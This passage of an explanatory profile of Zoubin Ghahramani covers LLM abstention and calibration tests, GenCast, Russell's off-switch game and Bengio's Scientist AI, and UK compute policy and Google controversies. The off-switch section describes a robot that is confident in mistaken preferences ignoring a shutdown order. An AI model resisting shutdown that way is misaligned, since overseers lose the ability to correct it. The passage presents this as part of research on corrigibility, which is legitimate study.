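They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. This cut errors but also cut accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the questions stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. That supports the claim about incentives, at least for a developer choosing between two finished systems. The experiment could not test the larger claim that leaderboards with penalties would lead companies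 to train different models.

Other tests suggest that stating the rule has little effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalty rose, regardless of the confidence they had stated, and their average scores fell well below zero. Adding an instruction to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

Moon's experiment distinguishes following the rule from reacting to its wording. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. That figure alone could mislead an evaluator into concluding that the models had become properly cautious, because with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line,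 the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, whereas a model following the rule would abstain at least as often.

To test whether the models were just bad at estimating how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each one its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, and asked it to choose whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this exercise, at 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about real questions still barely changed with the threshold.

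So part of the problem is the step from probability to action. Ghahramani's framework treats that step separately, and engineers can do the same by leaving it to ordinary code. Moon took each model's P(True), corrected it using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if the corrected value exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, scores were clearly better than when the choice of whether to answer was left to the models.

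The gain depended on the questions being similar to those used to make the correction. When Moon made the correction with one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, on subjects of varying popularity, the system answered too often at the 75% threshold and did worse than if it had never answered. Ovadia and colleagues had found the same weakness in temperature scaling in 2019. Training a model to follow thresholds was no more robust. One such model answered 1% of questions at the 75% threshold, but more than 90% once Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words."

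None of these tests used a posterior over the model's weights, which remains hard to approximate in networks of this size. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) describes a new method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that estimates how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

### Where it has worked: the weather

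Weather forecasting offers better conditions. Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called GenCast in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024). Ghahramani is not an author of the paper. GenCast uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to refine random noise into a plausible state twelve hours ahead, then repeats this until it reaches fifteen days. Starting again from different noise produces a different forecast. If 10 out of 50 forecasts include a storm in a town, the forecast chance of a storm there is 20%.

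The main score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, y is what happened, and E denotes an average. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster is certain that tomorrow will reach 23 degrees and another gives equal chances to 17 and 23. If the temperature turns out to be 20, the first scores 3 and the second 1.5. If it turns out to be 23, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 1.5. The rule rewards confidence when the forecast is right, and on average forecasters do best by reporting their real probabilities.

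Price and colleagues found that GenCast scored better than ENS, the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and then the leading system of its kind, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. GenCast produced a fifteen-day forecast in eight minutes on one of Google's specialised chips. Google reported in November 2025 that a successor, WeatherNext 2, beat the previous model on 99.9% of such combinations. WeatherNext 2 combines four separately trained networks, a small deep ensemble, to represent model uncertainty, and adds random noise within each to represent randomness in the weather. WeatherNext 3 existed by September 2026, according to Moon.fm.

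This is good evidence that machine learning can produce useful probabilities at scale. It applies only partly to language models, because a weather model forecasts the same quantities every day and its forecasts can soon be checked against what happened. A chatbot answers questions of every kind, and often nobody checks the answers. Its developers also have to decide what score to train it on, the difficulty Kalai and colleagues identified.

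### Sound beliefs and good aims

Even perfect calibration would not change a machine's aims. An expected-value calculation uses probabilities for how likely each outcome is and a separate set of numbers for how much each outcome is worth. A program for defrauding pensioners, for example, would be more effective with calibrated estimates of who will pay.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, and which begin unsure what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, shows why this uncertainty could make a machine accept correction. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth +2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0.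 If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = +6, so the robot does best by letting the owner decide.

The incentive disappears if the robot is certain that the plan is good, since consulting the owner then adds nothing. It also weakens if the owner makes mistakes. In this example, deferring stops being worthwhile once the owner chooses wrongly 40% of the time. A deeper problem, which Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), is that the designers may give the robot a mistaken model of human preferences. The robot can then become confident of the wrong preferences and ignore an order to shut down.

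Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers to build a machine with no aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI". One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The system could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% risk of harm from an action, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 20% risk. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, whereas one using only the more probable theory would allow it.

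This approach is close to Ghahramani's mathematics and has the same difficulties. Someone has to make the averaging feasible in a very large model, and the theories the system considers have to include the one that predicts the harm. The approach also does not stop people from misusing the system's answers.

Russell and Bengio both propose uncertainty as a way to keep very capable machines under control. Ghahramani has a more modest aim in his *Nature* review, his Oxford lecture and his work on dropout. He wants probabilities that people and machines can rely on when making decisions, and he does not claim there that uncertainty would keep very capable machines under control.

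## What has he said and done about responsible AI progress?

Ghahramani has dealt with the wider development of AI mainly as a research executive speaking for Google and as the leader of a review of Britain's computing power, which the government asked him to carry out in 2022. These jobs required him to take positions on when a company should publish criticism of its own research, who should have access to powerful computers, and how to release a model that may go wrong.

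### A rejected critique at Google

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a computer could design certain parts of a chip better than people, and in hours rather than months. "Stronger Baselines", a paper by a team led by Google machine learning scientist Satrajit Chatterjee, disputed some of their claims. Google told the team it would not publish the paper, and fired Chatterjee soon afterwards, in March 2022, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Another Firing Among Google's AI Brain Trust, and More Discord*.

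Ghahramani, then a vice president at Google Research, defended the refusal to publish the critique. He said Google had investigated its claims and they "did not meet our standards for publication", according to Gizchina's *Google Fires Its AI Researchers Who Doubt New Technologies*. Google also stood by the original findings.

The critics replied that withholding the rebuttal broke the company's own principles. Google had at first let Chatterjee work on the rebuttal, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*. It dismissed him after an internal committee had rejected the rebuttal and the team hoped to take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* reports conflicting accounts from his lawyer, Laurie Burgess, and Anna Goldie, one of the researchers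 behind the *Nature* paper. Burgess said he had spent two years urging Google to address the problem. Goldie said he had harassed her and her colleague Azalia Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them, which Burgess denied. Google said only that it had fired him "with cause", and Chatterjee later sued the company in California.

Ghahramani's quoted remark bears only on whether the critique was right, which is a separate question from whether Google treated its author fairly. A company can have good reasons to reject a weak paper, but Google was judging an attack on one of its own celebrated results, and outsiders can't tell from the phrase "our standards" which standard the critique failed to meet.

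### The case for public computers

The government review was about "compute", meaning processors, memory, storage and networks on a far larger scale than in everyday computers. Ghahramani worked on it with four other experts, from the industry body techUK, the consultancy Accenture and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford. They published *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* in March 2023. Ghahramani had experience of both public and commercial AI research in Britain. A speaker biography from MIT Technology Review lists him as founding Cambridge Director of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

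In his covering letter, Ghahramani wrote that he had never in his career felt "the immensity of the technological opportunity that we have now". He added that public investment in compute for AI was "seriously lagging". The panel's figures support this. Britain had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity in November 2022, and its most powerful machine, ARCHER2, ranked 28th. Researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the standard processor for training neural networks. One Italian supercomputer had 14,000, and Meta had used 21,400.

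The review illustrates the shortage with a 2020 project in which researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind trained a neural network to approximate the equation that governs how electrons behave in molecules. The work could eventually speed up the search for drugs and batteries. The researchers needed 850,000 hours of accelerator time. No public facility in Britain could supply it, commercial cloud services cost too much and lacked fast enough connections between chips, and the industrial partners could not offer their own machines. The team used a German supercomputer instead.

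The panel made ten recommendations, on planning, coordination, wider use, a very large supercomputer, cloud access, AI research, energy, skills, security and international partnerships. The most specific ones were about hardware. The panel said the government should set up an AI Research Resource by summer 2023, with at least 3,000 top-quality accelerators for universities and companies. It also said the government should immediately provide at least 250 petaflops of general capacity, about twelve times that of ARCHER2, and reach "exascale", a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026.

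The number 3,000 was modest for the time. French researchers had trained BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100s over four months. If the work divided perfectly, 3,000 of the same chips would have finished it in about two weeks. That many chips would let academics train and study large models of their own, but not keep up with the leading companies. The panel cited Anthropic's estimate that the American public sector would need about 100,000 accelerators to compete with private laboratories.

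Ghahramani's employer sells cloud computing, so he had a possible conflict of interest. The panel recommended more use of commercial cloud, but it also wrote that cloud services could not replace public machines and that some researchers found them too expensive. Its most costly proposals were for public infrastructure.

### One paragraph on AI risk

The panel linked computing power to responsibility, arguing that without enough of it Britain could not steer the most advanced AI in line with its own values. The argument has some merit, because academics who can train large models can test companies' claims about them instead of relying on whatever access a company grants. But the same machines can help someone build a dangerous system, and the panel gave that problem one paragraph.

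The paragraph warns that AI research is increasingly "dual-use", able to serve good or harmful ends, and says the government "may wish to consider" how such research undergoes ethics and safety oversight. It also suggests that the government could support research into technical ways to monitor and verify how developers use compute to train and run advanced systems. The ten recommendations include neither of these proposals.

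Five AI policy specialists, including one from OpenAI, objected in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues) that the panel had failed to provide adequate strategies for responsible use. In the version from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, they complained of "only a short paragraph in a long report". They argued that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, because the necessary hardware is concentrated in few places, easy to count and hard to duplicate. In their view, a government could therefore monitor the riskiest projects and leave everyone else alone. They proposed tiered access to public compute and a requirement for companies to report training runs, with licences as a possible later step.

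The critics are right about the recommendations. The government had asked the panel what compute the country needed and how to provide it, which partly explains the gap, but the panel also made detailed proposals on energy use and cyber-security. The two sides are closer on technique than the tone of the response implies. A reporting rule works only if someone can check the reports, and the panel suggested research on checking. They differ on whether the government should impose duties on developers, which the panel did not propose.

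### What the government has done since

techUK's *Spending Review 2025* credits the review with leading to the AI Research Resource, though techUK is not a neutral judge because one of its directors sat on the review's panel. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the first stage cost £250 million and paid for two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol.

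The Conservative government announced the very large supercomputer, an £800 million machine in Edinburgh. Its Labour successor cancelled the project, then promised £750 million for a new one ten months later, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge*. The two parties still dispute whether the original money was ever set aside. Builders completed the frame of the building in September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) from EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine.

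| The panel's proposal | Its deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision, then a roadmap | 2023, then spring 2024 | Compute Roadmap published in July 2025 |
| AI Research Resource | Summer 2023 | Two supercomputers in use; at least twentyfold expansion promised by 2030 |
| Full exascale machine | 2026 | Edinburgh supercomputer still in procurement; service expected in early 2028 |
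| National coordinating body | 2024 | Roadmap promised a set of National Supercomputing Centres, with Edinburgh the first |

The expansion will cost more than £1 billion, according to DSIT (2026), the government's technology department at the time. It is not yet settled whether the Edinburgh machine will reach exascale, as EPCC (2026) expects to know its full details only after the procurement. The government has also announced a new £750 million allocation for a national AI supercomputer under an AI Hardware Plan, according to Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026).

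The part of the plan that the government carried out seems to have worked. London Economics, a consultancy the government hired to evaluate the AI Research Resource, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users were assessing something they got for free, so their reports probably overstate its benefits.

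Keeping up is harder. Salmon notes that between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Another consultancy, Technopolis, expects demand for AI compute to grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, from 33-40 billion accelerator-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. The government has promised at least a twentyfold expansion by 2030. The two figures have different starting points, but they suggest that public machines, which now meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute, could meet a smaller share even if the government keeps its promise.

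### Announcing PaLM 2

On 10 May 2023, two months after the review, Google released PaLM 2, the language model that preceded Gemini. Ghahramani wrote the announcement, *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023). He reported that the model had been trained on text in more than 100 languages and was better than its predecessors at reasoning and programming. It came in four sizes, the smallest of which could run on a phone, and more than 25 Google products and features already used it. He also wrote that research had shown progress was not as simple as "bigger is better", and he stressed the importance of human feedback. He repeated the point about size at a press briefing. TechCrunch reported that Google gave few technical details there and did not reveal how many weights the model had.

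The post contains little about safety. A medical version, Med-PaLM 2, would go first to a small group of customers, whose feedback would help identify "safe, helpful use cases". Gemini, still in training, would become available once Google had "rigorously tested" it for safety. Ghahramani did not describe the tests, the results that would delay a release, or any role for outside evaluators. Google promises on its PaLM 2 page that the model follows the company's "responsible AI development practices", but that is the company's wording, not Ghahramani's.

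Given Ghahramani's research, it is more surprising that the post never mentions uncertainty. It reports that Med-PaLM 2 was the first large language model to perform at "expert" level on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. An exam score does not measure whether the model is less confident when it is wrong, which Ghahramani had treated as vital in health care in his Oxford lecture six years earlier. A hospital would have needed that information to decide whether to trust the model, although a product announcement is not a technical paper and starting with a few customers is a sensible precaution.

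### Questions in London

In April 2024 Ghahramani was on the programme of two conferences within three days. MIT Technology Review's *Generating AI's Path Forward* (2024) advertised an EmTech session on "realistic timelines" and the steps to a safe and productive future for AI, though this is the organisers' description, not his. His own views are clearer in the transcript of a panel discussion that the business magazine Fortune (2024) held in London.

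The moderator, Jeremy Kahn, raised a problem with Gemini's pictures of people. Google had tried to make them more diverse, but the model then rarely produced white people, even when historical accuracy required them. Ghahramani defended the aim, saying that someone who asks for a picture of a nurse or a company director may live on any continent, and the answer should be relevant to them. But the guardrails "were clearly wrong", he said, and Google had withdrawn the feature to improve it. He described this as part of a healthy process in which companies release new tools, learn what people find useful or offensive, and revise them. He did not say how Google would decide which pictures were acceptable, or how it might catch the next such mistake before release.

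Learning from complaints is reasonable when mistakes are easy to see and reverse, as with a silly picture. Later in the same discussion, Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty, said it hardly matters which algorithm decides whether a website displays a red or blue jumper, but a medical decision can be a matter of life and death. The makers of the pedestrian-detection software in Ghahramani's Oxford lecture cannot wait for complaints, because its mistakes can also be a matter of life and death.

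Kahn also asked whether Google was overstating what AI could do for science. A DeepMind paper in *Nature* had announced 2.2 million new crystals, and critics said many would be hard to make. Ghahramani stood by the paper, which had passed peer review, and welcomed the debate. He said that researchers publish, others question the results, "and hopefully the truth comes out". That describes science well when critics are free to publish, but Chatterjee's team worked for the company whose result they disputed, and that company decided whether their paper could appear.

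Nobody on the panel asked Ghahramani about catastrophic risks or about slowing AI down, and he raised neither. The closest question came from a journalist at The Times, about the concentration of power in the few companies that can afford to build the largest models. Ghahramani answered that new companies were producing excellent models almost every week, that open models were lowering the barriers to entry, and that cloud providers make their tools widely available. Training the largest models is expensive, but a company only has to do it once before others can build on the result. "I'm not concerned about that myself," he said, though he added that it remained to be seen what the next few years would bring.

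A year earlier he had put his name to a warning that the gap in compute between universities and private companies could widen further. The two positions are compatible if people only need access to a finished model, as is often true of start-ups building products. But a researcher studying how a training choice affects a model's honesty or calibration has to be able to train one, which was the panel's argument for buying the machines.
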